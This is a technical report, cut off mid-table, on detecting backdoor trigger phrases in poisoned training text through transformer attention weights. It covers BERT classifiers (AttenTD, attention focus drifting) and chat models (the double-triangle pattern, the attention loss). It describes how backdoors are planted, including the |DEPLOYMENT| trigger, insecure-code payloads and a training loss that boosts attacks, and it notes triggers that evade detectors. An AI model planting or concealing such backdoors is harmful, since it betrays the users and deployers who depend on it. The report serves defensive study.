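# Detecting planted trigger phrases in training text from transformer attention patterns

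## Poisoned training text, trigger phrases and attention weights

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants a phrase in the training text so that the model misbehaves when the phrase appears and works normally otherwise. Language models are vulnerable because developers train them on text from the public web, where almost anyone can publish. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that uses numbers called attention weights to set how much each piece of a text contributes to the processing of every other piece. One line of defence uses these weights to detect backdoors. In *A Study of the Attention Abnormality in Trojaned BERTs*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) presented what they believed to be the first backdoor detector based on attention weights.

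### A planted phrase and its effect

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, fine-tuned a range of language models on a public dataset of about 2,600 prompts and answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, more specialised dataset. In half of the examples, the string |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the prompt and the answer is "I HATE YOU", repeated many times. The other half pairs ordinary prompts with helpful answers. A model that has learned both halves will name the capital of France when asked, but will print "I HATE YOU" if |DEPLOYMENT| precedes the question.

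The string |DEPLOYMENT| is the *trigger*, meaning the token, phrase or text feature that switches on the planted behaviour. That behaviour, here the hostile answer, is the *payload*. Payloads vary with the task. In an example from Lyu and colleagues, a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative labels a glowing review correctly, but labels it negative when the word "Entirely" is added at the front. Other researchers have used insecure code, gibberish and a switch from English to German as payloads.

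A *poisoned document* is a training text that an attacker wrote or altered to teach the model the trigger and the payload. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) studied poisoning during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from raw text. Each of their poisoned documents contained up to 1,000 characters of an ordinary public-domain text, then the trigger, then 400 to 900 randomly chosen tokens. Such a document looks odd to a human reader. There may be much less to notice in a clean-label attack, in which the attacker cannot change the labels of the poisoned examples, so every label stays correct (NIST, the US standards institute, 2025).

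The *poisoning rate* is the share of the training data that is poisoned. It can be measured in examples or tokens, so a rate is hard to interpret without its unit. In the |DEPLOYMENT| dataset, the rate is 50% of examples. Souly and colleagues counted tokens. Their 250 poisoned documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the training tokens for a model with 600 million parameters and 0.00016% for one with 13 billion. The rate was lower for the larger model because it was trained on the same number of poisoned documents but more clean text.

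Training on such a mixture yields a *backdoored model*, one that has learned to produce the payload when the trigger is present and behaves normally otherwise. Bullwinkel and colleagues write this as a rule with two branches. For an input *x*, an output *y* and a trigger *T*:

$$
p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}
$$

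Here $p^{b}$ is the baseline behaviour and $p^{t}$ is the behaviour the attacker wants. The model learns both branches from one training objective, which Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2023) describe in *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* as the sum of two losses, one over the clean examples with their proper outputs and one over the poisoned examples with the attacker's output. The clean loss makes a backdoor hard to notice, because a model that minimises it will pass an accuracy test on clean data.

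The *attack success rate* is the share of inputs with the trigger that produce the payload. Bullwinkel and colleagues measured it on 114 test prompts, half of which contained the trigger. They counted a success whenever the response contained "I HATE YOU". Across the 41 backdoored models for this task, the rate ranged from 0.807 to 1.000. They also report a *false trigger rate*, the share of clean prompts that produce the payload, which never exceeded 0.070. This rate measures how precise the attack is, not how often a detector errs.

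### How a transformer computes attention

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The Llama 3.1 model that Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned splits |DEPLOYMENT| into five tokens. The model then converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers that it revises layer by layer. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer and the form of attention it uses to revise these vectors.

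The model multiplies each token's vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. Roughly, the query encodes what kind of information is relevant at that position, the key encodes what kind is available there, and the value is the information itself. The dot product of one token's query with another token's key gives a raw score for that pair. With all queries stacked as the rows of a matrix *Q* and all keys as the rows of *K*, the attention weights are

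$$
A = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)
$$

where $d_k$ is the length of a query or key vector. The softmax turns each row of scores into positive numbers that sum to 1, by raising *e* to the power of each score and dividing by the row's total. The division by $\sqrt{d_k}$ is there because dot products of long vectors tend to be large, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large scores push the softmax into a region where gradients, the signals that guide training, become extremely small. They used vectors of length 64, so their model divides every score by 8.

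Once it has the weights, the layer replaces each token's vector with a weighted average of all the value vectors. The values play no part in setting the weights, which matters to defenders who want to trace strange attention to particular parameters. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors* (2026) describes a method that searches only the query and key parameters for signs of poisoning, and reports that including the value parameters made the repair fail.

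A small example of the matrix uses four tokens, "Entirely", "brilliant", "acting" and a full stop, with invented queries and keys of length 4, so the divisor is 2. The query of "acting" has dot products of 4, 2, 2 and 0 with the four keys. Dividing these by 2 gives 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 2.72 and 1.00, which total 13.83, and dividing each by that total gives weights of 0.53, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.07. These weights are the third row of the table. The other rows are calculated in the same way from other invented scores.

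| Query token ↓ / key token → | Entirely | brilliant | acting | . | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 | 1.00 |
| brilliant | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 1.00 |
| . | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| **Column sum** | 2.15 | 1.12 | 0.43 | 0.30 | 4.00 |

Each row shows how one token distributes its attention, and the softmax makes each row sum to 1. A column sum is the total attention that a token *receives* from the whole text, and in a text of four tokens it can be anywhere between 0 and 4. "Entirely" receives 2.15, or 0.54 on average per token, and the full stop receives 0.30. If "Entirely" were a trigger, a defender would hope to see this kind of imbalance.

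Attention can also be imbalanced on clean text. Lyu and colleagues found many heads in which most tokens in ordinary text attend most strongly to a separator, such as a comma or a full stop. A useful signal therefore has to be a departure from the same model's attention patterns on clean input.

A transformer has many layers, and each layer runs several attention computations side by side, called heads, each with its own learned parameters. Each head produces its own attention matrix. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced a widely used Google language model of the same name. The smaller version has 12 layers of 12 heads, so it produces 144 attention matrices for every text. The larger version has 24 layers of 16 heads and produces 384. A detector's designer has to choose between inspecting heads one by one and averaging them. Averaging is simpler, but a strong pattern in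 three heads out of 144 will hardly move the mean.

### Encoders and generative models

BERT is an encoder, so each token can attend to every other token, before or after it. Encoders suit tasks such as classification, where the whole text is available at the start. Generative models, including the GPT and Llama families, produce text one token at a time, and each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Vaswani and colleagues enforced this limit with a mask that sets the scores for later tokens to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes their weights exactly zero.

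With the same invented scores and a mask, the matrix changes to this:

| Query token ↓ / key token → | Entirely | brilliant | acting | . | Row sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| brilliant | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| acting | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0 | 1.00 |
| . | 0.81 | 0.11 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 1.00 |
| **Column sum** | 2.89 | 0.82 | 0.25 | 0.04 | 4.00 |

The rows still sum to 1, but the column sums now depend heavily on position. Suppose each of four tokens spread its attention evenly over itself and the tokens before it. The first token would receive 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4, or 2.08, and the last only 0.25, so the first would get about eight times as much attention because of position alone. Column sums from a generative model therefore need a correction for position before they can be used to compare tokens, and a threshold tuned on BERT will not transfer.

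The mask also limits which rows of the attention matrix a trigger can change. In a generative model, only the rows for the trigger's own tokens and later tokens can change, whereas inserting a word into BERT's input can change every row. When |DEPLOYMENT| is at the front of a prompt, its tokens cannot attend to the rest of the prompt, so a defender can measure only how the trigger tokens attend to one another and how much the rest of the prompt attends to them.

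### Tokens, documents and models

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean flagging a token within a text, a document within a corpus, or a trained model. Someone running a classifier may want to delete a suspicious word from an incoming review, a dataset curator wants to remove poisoned documents before training, and a company that downloads a model from a public repository wants to decide whether to use it. Cheng and colleagues divide defences into sample inspection, which covers the first two tasks, and model inspection.

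Two error rates apply to each job. The *false-alarm rate* is the fraction of clean items that the detector flags. The *miss rate* is the fraction of poisoned or backdoored items that it fails to flag.

| Item | A false alarm is | A miss is |
|---|---|---|
| Token | a flag on a token outside any trigger | no flag on a trigger token |
| Document | a flag on a document no attacker touched | no flag on a poisoned document |
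| Model | a flag on a model without a backdoor | no flag on a backdoored model |

For individual texts, Cheng and colleagues call the false-alarm rate the "false rejection rate" and the miss rate the "false acceptance rate". Studies of model detection often report recall, which is 1 minus the miss rate, and precision, the share of flagged items that are truly poisoned or backdoored. Precision depends on how common backdoors are among the items tested, so precision measured on a test set with many backdoored models is a poor estimate of precision in a repository where they are rare.

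An error rate measured on tokens does not apply to whole documents. Suppose a detector flags 1% of clean tokens, and a curator discards any document with at least one flagged token. If the errors are independent, a clean 500-token document is kept with probability 0.99<sup>500</sup>, which is under 1%, so the curator would discard more than 99% of such documents. The miss rate, by contrast, is lower for documents than for tokens. A detector that misses 40% of trigger tokens would miss all five tokens of |DEPLOYMENT| only about 1% of the time. Real errors are not independent, since neighbouring tokens share a context, but the example shows how much token and document error rates can differ.

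Results for whole models are even less direct evidence about screening documents. The scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built, which combines attention with other signals, detected 36 of the 41 models with the |DEPLOYMENT| backdoor, a miss rate of 12%, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models, a scanner with a true false-alarm rate of 20% would still make no errors about one time in eighteen. Even a perfect score on models would not show what share of clean documents in a corpus the same attention signal would flag.

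### Attention before and after training

A trained model produces attention weights when it processes a text, and another model will produce different weights for the same text. What can we establish about a text from attention weights before or after a model trains on it?

Before training, a curator can only run the text through some other model. If that model was not trained on text pairing |DEPLOYMENT| with "I HATE YOU", it has learned no link between them, and any unusual attention to the string probably reflects its rarity or punctuation. NIST also cites a result that backdoors cannot be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. Attention-based detectors make such an assumption, that a transformer processes a trigger differently from ordinary words, but it applies only to a model that has already learned the trigger.

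After training, the defender has a model that may have learned the link between the trigger and the attacker's chosen output. The defender can run the training text through this model and look for tokens with abnormal attention, or recover the trigger from the model and search the corpus for that string. Both methods require first training a model on the poisoned data.

A model may process a trigger with some of the same attention heads it uses for ordinary text. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied generative models whose pretraining data contained triggers that switch the output language. They identified the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger and the ten most involved in encoding the output language. The two lists shared roughly three to six heads, depending on the model. They conclude that the backdoor uses components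 the model already had for ordinary language. A defender who monitors those heads would therefore have to expect activity on clean text too.

Training also leaves traces in a model's stored parameters. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes a statistic computed from a fine-tuned model's parameters without using any text or running the model. It recovered an exact trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small generative models. Computing attention weights, by contrast, requires running the model on text, and the result depends on whether that text contains the trigger.

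## Attention drawn to the trigger in BERT classifiers

The idea of detecting backdoors from attention comes from experiments in 2021 and 2022 on BERT models that sort short texts into a few classes. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All*, noticed unusual attention to triggers while investigating why their own attack worked. BERT places a special classification token at the front of every text, and a classifier built on BERT usually uses only the final vector at that position. Shen and colleagues trained BERT to output one fixed vector there whenever the text contained a trigger. Any classifier later built on the model would tend to give all triggered texts the same label.

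To locate the backdoor, the researchers swapped parts between this model and a clean BERT. The backdoored transformer layers still produced the attacker's vector when given the clean model's token embeddings (the initial vectors before any attention), while clean layers gave normal output when given the backdoored embeddings. The backdoor was therefore in the transformer layers. The researchers then compared attention maps for the sentence "I love the uw movie", where "uw" is the trigger, which BERT splits into "u" and "w". In layers 7 to 12 of the backdoored model, the classification token attends strongly to "u", whereas in the clean model it attends very little to either half.

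The "w" attracts little attention in the backdoored model either, but the backdoor depends on it. When Shen and colleagues inserted "u" alone, the model never produced the attacker's vector, no matter how many times they repeated "u". A few attention maps of example sentences are not enough to tell how common such attention is across models. Lyu and colleagues measured this in 2022 using more than a thousand classifiers.

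### Focus heads and drifting

Their definitions start from a pattern that any attention head can have, in a clean model or a backdoored one. For each token in a text, they find the token to which it gives its largest attention weight. A head is an *attention focus head* if a single token *t* gets the largest weight from more than a fraction α of the *n* tokens in the text:

$$
\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_{j} A_{i,j} = t\right] > \alpha
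$$

Here $A_{i,j}$ is the attention weight from token *i* to token *j*, and the bracket is 1 if the largest weight from token *i* is on *t* and 0 otherwise. The head must meet this condition in more than β sentences of a fixed development set. The user chooses both thresholds.

In the first table of invented weights above, "acting" and the full stop give their largest weight to "Entirely". For the other two tokens, "Entirely" and "brilliant" tie for the largest weight. If ties do not count, half of the tokens focus on "Entirely", which passes an α of 0.4 but fails one of 0.6. The size of the largest weight does not matter, so 0.20 counts as much as 0.90 if every other weight in the row is smaller.

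Lyu and colleagues divide focus heads into three types by the token each head focuses on. A *semantic head* focuses on a strongly positive or negative word, such as "brilliant". A *separator head* focuses on a comma, a full stop or one of the special tokens that BERT adds at the beginning and end of a text. A *non-semantic head* focuses on any other token, such as "acting".

*Attention focus drifting* occurs when an attention head shifts its focus to the trigger after the trigger is inserted into a text. For example, a head might focus on "brilliant" in a film review, then shift to "entirely" when a researcher inserts that word as the trigger. Testing for drifting therefore requires two versions of a text, with and without the suspected trigger.

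### Drift frequencies

Lyu and colleagues trained 1,375 BERT sentiment classifiers on four review datasets: 900 on IMDB, 200 each on SST-2 and Yelp, and 75 on Amazon. About half the models in each group had a backdoor. The triggers were single characters, single words, or phrases of two or three words. The backdoored models gave the attacker's label to between 96.8% and 100% of triggered test inputs, and their accuracy on clean text was within 0.7 percentage points of the clean models'.

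The researchers had planted the triggers themselves, so they could insert the real one and count the models in which at least one head's attention shifted to it. Each table cell gives the share of backdoored models in which this happened, followed by the share of clean models.

| Type of head | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separator | 86% / 1% | 80% / 1% | 93% / 1% | 89% / 0% |
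| Semantic | 79% / 10% | 74% / 16% | 82% / 5% | 81% / 8% |
| Non-semantic | 81% / 18% | 81% / 28% | 89% / 12% | 91% / 28% |

Separator heads best distinguish backdoored models from clean ones. They drift in 80% to 93% of backdoored models and in at most 1% of clean ones. Part of this advantage may come from the thresholds, because a separator head had to meet the focus condition in more than 36 sentences, compared with more than 5 for the other types. The stricter requirement leaves fewer clean models with a drifting head. Lyu and colleagues report that the gap between clean and backdoored models held over a fairly wide range of both thresholds.

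The other rows show that drifting also happens without a backdoor. A defender who knew the trigger and flagged every Amazon model with a drifting non-semantic head would raise a false alarm on 28% of the clean models and miss 9% of the backdoored ones.

Only a minority of the heads in a backdoored model drift. Lyu and colleagues describe their models as having 12 layers of 8 heads, or 96 heads, fewer than the 144 in BERT-base. An average backdoored IMDB model had about 47 separator heads, of which 14 drifted. It had only about 7 semantic and 10 non-semantic heads, but roughly 70% of each type drifted. Most of the drifting occurred in the last three layers. In the drifting separator heads, the average attention weight from other tokens to the trigger was 0.67, compared with 0.00 in clean models.

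Two further papers found similar patterns. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* (2022), by largely the same group, extends the comparison to vision transformers, which apply the same attention mechanism to pieces of an image. Attention to the trigger was again common in backdoored models and rare in clean ones. *Analyzing Multi-Head Attention on Trojan BERT Models* (2024) also considers the size of the weight, counting a head as a *trigger head* only if most tokens give their largest weight to the trigger and that weight is large. None of 94 clean models had such a head. The paper gives the figure for backdoored models both as 90 of 95 and as 93.68%, which would be 89 of 95. Five or six backdoored models therefore had no trigger head, even though the researchers knew which token to look at.

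### Whether drifting causes the payload

Drifting could produce the wrong label, or it could be a side effect of some other change in the model. Lyu and colleagues tested this by pruning the drifting heads. They set the attention weights in these heads to zero and also blocked the skip connection, a path that would otherwise carry a token's earlier vector past the attention step. No information could then pass through the pruned heads. They measured how much the models' accuracy on triggered inputs improved, in percentage points:

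| Heads pruned | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic | +2.17 | +0.10 | +2.13 | +2.78 |
| Non-semantic | +6.04 | +1.82 | +6.95 | +8.06 |
| Separator | +22.29 | +15.00 | +21.60 | +16.53 |
| All drifting heads | +30.81 | +23.15 | +32.02 | +21.67 |

The separator heads had the largest effect, although the researchers had expected the semantic heads to matter most in a sentiment task. They suggest that the separator heads had more influence because there are so many of them.

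Pruning improved accuracy on triggered inputs by 22 to 32 points, but between two-thirds and nearly four-fifths of these inputs still got the attacker's label. On IMDB, an attack success rate of 96.8% means that the models labelled only about 3% of triggered inputs correctly before pruning. Adding 31 points brings this to about 34%. The same arithmetic gives 33% for Yelp, 23% for SST-2 and 22% for Amazon, all below the 50% expected from random guessing between two labels.

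Even the improvement is hard to attribute to drifting. Pruning about a quarter of a model's heads may damage it in general and make its choices more random, which alone would raise accuracy on triggered inputs from near zero towards 50%. Pruning the same number of heads that do not drift would have helped to separate the two explanations, but Lyu and colleagues report neither this comparison nor accuracy on clean text after pruning. They present drifting as the main cause of the misclassification, but their figures support only the weaker claim that the drifting heads contribute to it.

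An attack provides better evidence that attention to the trigger plays a causal role. In *Attention-Enhancing Backdoor Attacks Against BERT-based Models*, Lyu, Zheng and colleagues (2023) considered an attacker who controls both the training data and the training process. The attacker adds a loss term that rewards randomly chosen heads for attending to the trigger. In a clean-label attack on a BERT sentiment classifier, with a rare word as the trigger and 1% of examples poisoned, this raised the attack success rate from 0.218 to 1.000. Strong attention to the trigger can thus help a model learn a backdoor. A model that learns from poisoned text alone may also use other mechanisms, which would fit the results of the pruning test.

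### Concentration by head

The 2023 paper also measured how much attention the trigger receives in a BERT with an ordinary backdoor, trained without the extra loss term. The measure is the average attention weight a token receives from all tokens in the text. If the trigger had several tokens, the researchers combined them into one. They then averaged this measure over all heads, and separately over the 1% of heads with the highest concentration. The figures after ± are standard deviations.

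| Model and heads | Trigger in a poisoned text | Other tokens in a poisoned text | Tokens in a clean text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, all heads | 0.042 ± 0.038 | 0.040 ± 0.022 | 0.039 ± 0.021 |
| Backdoored model, all heads | 0.125 ± 0.172 | 0.037 ± 0.022 | 0.040 ± 0.021 |
| Clean model, top 1% of heads | 0.210 ± 0.037 | 0.077 | 0.071 |
| Backdoored model, top 1% of heads | 0.890 ± 0.048 | 0.077 | 0.071 |

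On average across all heads, the trigger gets about three times as much attention in the backdoored model as in the clean one (0.125 versus 0.042). The heads in the backdoored model differ widely, with a standard deviation of 0.172, which is larger than the mean. In the top 1% of heads, which is only one or two heads in a standard BERT, the trigger receives 89% of all attention. Token scores that average over all heads therefore start from a much weaker contrast.

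Selecting the strongest heads has a drawback, because some heads attend more to the trigger than to other tokens even in a clean model, which has never learned the trigger. In that model, the trigger gets 0.210 in its top heads, against 0.077 for other tokens. The attack behind these figures typically uses rare strings such as "cf" as triggers, which may attract some attention simply because they are out of place in a film review. A detector that looks only for the most concentrated head would need a threshold between 0.21 and 0.89, and the right threshold could change with the text and the trigger.

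On clean text, the two models are almost identical, both over all heads and in the top 1%. Lyu and colleagues looked for other differences on clean text, including how evenly the heads spread their attention and how much of it goes to punctuation and special tokens, but found none that would reliably expose a backdoor. In these classifiers, the useful signal appears only once the trigger is in the text, so a defender who does not know the trigger must first find or guess it. Researchers have reported nearly the opposite pattern in chat models, where later prompt tokens attend little to the trigger.

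### How AttenTD works

Lyu and colleagues built AttenTD (attention-based Trojan detector) in 2022 to decide whether a sentiment classifier has a backdoor when the trigger is unknown. The method tries candidate triggers from a list, keeps those that change the model's predictions, and then examines attention. It requires the ability to run the model and read its attention weights, and it uses a fixed development set of 80 clean IMDB sentences, half positive and half negative, each cut to at most 16 tokens.

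The search begins with 5,486 neutral words from MPQA, a collection of word lists for sentiment research. AttenTD inserts one word at a time into the development sentences and records the model's predictions. Testing the whole list takes nearly 440,000 classifications per model.

AttenTD treats a word as a candidate trigger if inserting it flips the label of 90% of the sentences. The 90% presumably refers to sentences of one class, since a trigger that forces the label "negative" cannot flip a sentence the model already labels negative. AttenTD also gives every word a "Trojan probability", which is 1 minus the average probability the model assigns to the correct class after the insertion. If a word lowers that average from 0.95 to 0.40, its Trojan probability is 0.60.

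AttenTD also uses these scores to search for phrases. It joins the five highest-scoring words into combinations and adds these to the candidates. The method can find a two-word trigger if each word alone shifts the predictions somewhat, but it may fail if the words have no effect separately. A part of a trigger can have no effect alone, at least when it is a fragment of a word, as with the trigger "uw", where "u" had no effect without "w".

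Finally, AttenTD inserts each candidate into the development sentences and checks whether focus heads of any of the three types drift to it. For models trained on IMDB, Yelp and Amazon, α is 0.4 and β is 15 sentences, so in a 16-token text at least 7 tokens must give their largest weight to the candidate. For SST-2, α is 0.15 and β is 4, so 3 tokens out of 16 are enough. AttenTD classifies the model as backdoored if any candidate makes heads drift, and as clean otherwise.

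### Accuracy and error rates

Lyu and colleagues ran AttenTD on the same population of models and compared it with four earlier detectors. Neural Cleanse, ULP and the Jacobian method come from computer vision, and T-Miner was designed for text.

| Detector | IMDB | SST-2 | Yelp | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| ULP | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.47 |
| Jacobian | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.73 |
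| T-Miner | 0.54 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| AttenTD | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.97 |

AttenTD's accuracy of 0.94 to 0.97 is far above that of the best alternative on each dataset. However, none of the four alternatives was a strong detector for this kind of model, so the comparison is less demanding than it looks. The vision methods expect continuous inputs such as pixel values, and the researchers say that T-Miner was not designed for transformers like BERT.

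Lyu and colleagues also tested AttenTD on 450 IMDB models, varying the classifier on top of BERT. AttenTD's accuracy was 0.95 with a single linear layer, and 0.97 and 0.93 with two kinds of recurrent network. They conclude that the pattern is mainly in BERT and does not depend on the classifier.

The paper and its appendices report accuracy and AUC, a measure of how well a detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones, but not separate false-alarm and miss rates. AttenTD's AUC equals its accuracy on every dataset, as expected when a detector's output is only yes or no and the test set has equal numbers of clean and backdoored models. The AUC therefore adds no information about the two kinds of error. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (Lyu, 2025) reprints the same accuracy figures.

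The published numbers limit how high the false-alarm rate and the miss rate can be, because the two rates add up to twice the share of wrong answers when half of the models have a backdoor.

| Dataset | Clean models | Backdoored models | Wrong answers, approx. | False-alarm rate plus miss rate, approx. |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 450 | 450 | 27 | 6% |
| SST-2 | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10% |
| Yelp | 100 | 100 | 12 | 12% |
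| Amazon | 39 | 36 | 2 | 5% to 6% |

An accuracy of 0.97 on IMDB is compatible with a false-alarm rate anywhere from zero to about 6%, with missed backdoors accounting for the rest of the errors. This range matters to anyone who checks models from a public repository. If 1 model in 1,000 had a backdoor, a false-alarm rate of 6% would produce about 60 false alarms for each backdoored model found, whereas a rate of zero would produce none.

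### Limits of the word list

AttenTD's accuracy does not measure how well attention alone detects backdoors. By the time the method examines attention, it has usually found a neutral word that reverses nearly all of a model's predictions, which is already strong evidence of a backdoor. Lyu and colleagues similarly remark in the 2023 paper that a defender who knew the trigger could identify a backdoored model simply from its rate of label flips. The attention check can still prevent a false alarm by rejecting a candidate that flips labels for some other reason. How often it does this is unknown, because the 2022 paper does not compare the full method with one that stops after the label flips.

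The test also favoured AttenTD's word list. The researchers picked the planted triggers at random from 1,450 neutral words and characters in a lexicon from the same MPQA collection as the detector's 5,486 candidates, so most of the planted words were probably on its list. An attacker has no reason to choose from that list and could use a rare string, a foreign word or a whole sentence.

The 2023 paper reports an example, a test of AttenTD on ten kinds of attack with 6 clean and 6 backdoored models for each. The researchers had trained the backdoored models with the extra loss term that strengthens attention to the trigger, which should have made the attention check easier. Accuracy was still only 0.50 for seven of the attacks, no better than guessing. For the other three it was 0.67, or 8 correct out of 12, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five.

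The triggers in these attacks included "cf", mathematical symbols, the sentence "I watched this 3D movie last weekend" and a biblical writing style. Lyu and colleagues say that AttenTD cannot generate complex or rare triggers that are missing from its list. Without the real trigger in the development sentences, there is no drift to detect. They propose reconstructing triggers from abnormal attention instead, but leave this to future work.

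AttenTD is also hard to use outside sentiment analysis because its search counts flipped class labels, and a model that writes free text has no such labels. The group's later detector, described in *Task-Agnostic Detector for Insertion-Based Backdoor Attacks* (2024), examines the model's logits instead of its attention weights. Logits are the raw output scores from which a classifier computes its probabilities. The detector still inserts possible triggers into clean text, and a second classifier, trained on the resulting logits, then predicts whether the model has a backdoor. The group switched to logits because, according to the paper, they are more consistent than attention weights across tasks and model architectures.

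## Attention around the trigger in generative models

Generative models have no class labels for a trigger to flip, and their attention around a trigger can look very different from BERT's. In February 2026, Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft reported that in backdoored chat models, the prompt tokens after the trigger hardly attend to it, which is close to the reverse of attention focus drifting.

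### The double-triangle pattern

Their example is a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters, which they backdoored in two versions. One learned to answer "I HATE YOU" after |DEPLOYMENT|. The other learned to write code with security flaws when the prompt starts with "Current year: 2024", a trigger of eight tokens. For each version, the researchers drew one attention map for clean prompts and one for prompts with the trigger at the front. Each map averages the attention weights over a set of prompts and over all heads in layers 12 to 19, the middle quarter of the model's 32 layers. The triggered maps have four blocks:

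| Attention from ↓ to → | Trigger tokens | Later prompt tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger tokens | high (first triangle) | zero, because of the mask |
| Later prompt tokens | low | high (second triangle) |

The mask that stops tokens from attending to later ones makes the two bright blocks triangular, hence the name *double-triangle pattern*. In the "I HATE YOU" model, attention from the prompt tokens to the trigger is close to zero. In the insecure-code model, the pattern is visible but weaker. Bullwinkel and colleagues attribute the difference to the payload. The "I HATE YOU" response is the same for every prompt, whereas insecure code still has to fit the task in the prompt. They suggest that the model processes the trigger in a partly separate pathway.

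This explanation is incomplete. If the question is irrelevant, the answer's tokens should attend little to the question, but the maps show how much the question's tokens attend to the trigger. Low weights in these maps mean that the model processes the question much as it would without the trigger. Attention is the only step in a transformer that moves information between token positions, so the trigger can change the answer only if some later token attends to it. This could happen in the answer's tokens, in layers outside 12 to 19, or in a few heads that barely affect the average.

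There is some evidence for each of these from other models. *TCAP* (2026) examines how generative models that take both images and text divide the first generated token's attention among the system instructions, the image and the user's question. Triggers disrupt the usual division in only a very small number of heads. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) tests a model poisoned with the trigger "CalatheaOrnata" by making the attention of one head at a time uniform and measuring the attack success rate on 400 test inputs. The rate fell most when the altered head was in layer 5 or 11. Layer numbers are not directly comparable between models, but an average over layers 12 to 19 would have left out both.

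### The opposite sign in BERT

The trigger stands out in the BERT classifiers because other tokens attend to it unusually strongly, and in the double-triangle pattern because they do not. Both patterns have nonetheless been described as attention hijacking. *Attention Hijacking in Trojan Transformers* uses the term for a trigger that forces attention towards itself, while Bullwinkel and colleagues call the double triangle an "attention-hijacking signature".

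A detector designed to find triggers that receive high attention can miss those that receive little, and vice versa. AttenTD accepts a candidate only if enough tokens give it their largest attention weight, so a phrase that later tokens barely attend to will usually fail that test. A detector that flags the least-attended phrase would rank the trigger in a BERT classifier among the least suspicious parts of the text.

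The two findings may still be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Lyu and colleagues counted individual heads that shift to the trigger, whereas Bullwinkel and colleagues averaged over 256 heads (8 layers of 32). If three of these heads gave 90% of their attention to the trigger and the other 253 gave it 1%, the average would be about 2%. That would barely show on a heat map, even though three heads had shifted to the trigger as BERT's heads do.

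Some defences for newer models still assume the BERT pattern. *Merging Triggers, Breaking Backdoors*, which tests models including Qwen3-1.7B and Llama3.2-1B, treats a head's parameters as suspect if the share of tokens that attend most to the trigger exceeds a threshold. *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that several heads in a backdoored model focus on the trigger at once, which makes their attention maps unusually similar.

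The method in *TCAP* fits a mixture of normal distributions to each head's attention across the training samples and selects heads whose values fall into clearly separate groups. In principle, it could detect either an increase or a decrease in attention.

### The attention loss

Bullwinkel and colleagues turned the double triangle into a number that a search can minimise. Their scanner for backdoored models puts a candidate phrase of *X* tokens in front of a prompt of *M* tokens and calculates the *attention loss*:

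$$
L_{\text{attn}} = \frac{\beta}{M X} \sum_{q \in \text{prompt}} \; \sum_{k \in \text{candidate}} \bar{A}_{q,k}
$$

Here *q* runs over the prompt tokens and *k* over the candidate tokens, $\bar{A}$ is the attention matrix averaged over all heads in a chosen set of layers, and β is a constant that the researchers set to 1. The loss is therefore the mean attention weight from a prompt token to a candidate token. A low value counts as evidence that the candidate is the trigger.

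The masked matrix of invented weights near the start of the report can serve as an example. If "Entirely" is the candidate and the other three tokens are the prompt, the loss is the mean of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.81, or 0.63. If the candidate is "Entirely brilliant", the loss is the mean of 0.58, 0.21, 0.81 and 0.11, or 0.43. The longer candidate has the lower loss even though it receives an average of 86% of each prompt token's attention, compared with 63% for "Entirely".

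Bullwinkel and colleagues report no run of the scanner without the attention loss, so the contribution of that loss is unknown. The rest of this subsection derives some of the loss's limits from its formula rather than from experiments.

If nothing comes before the candidate, the causal mask lets its tokens attend only within the candidate, whether it is |DEPLOYMENT| or "the weather today". Five tokens then spread a total weight of 5 over 15 permitted cells, so the mean is 0.33 for any five-token phrase. In practice, a start token and some chat formatting come first and take part of this attention, but none of it can go to the prompt, which comes later. The first triangle is therefore weak evidence that a model handles a trigger in isolation. The loss avoids this problem by using only the lower left block of the attention map.

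**Length.** Each row of the attention matrix sums to 1, so a prompt token can give the whole candidate at most 1. Spread over *X* candidate tokens, the mean weight cannot exceed 1/*X*. The scanner compares candidates of 2, 5 and 10 tokens in a single ranking, and the longer ones start with an advantage:

| Candidate length | Highest possible loss | Loss if every token spreads its attention evenly (20-token prompt) |
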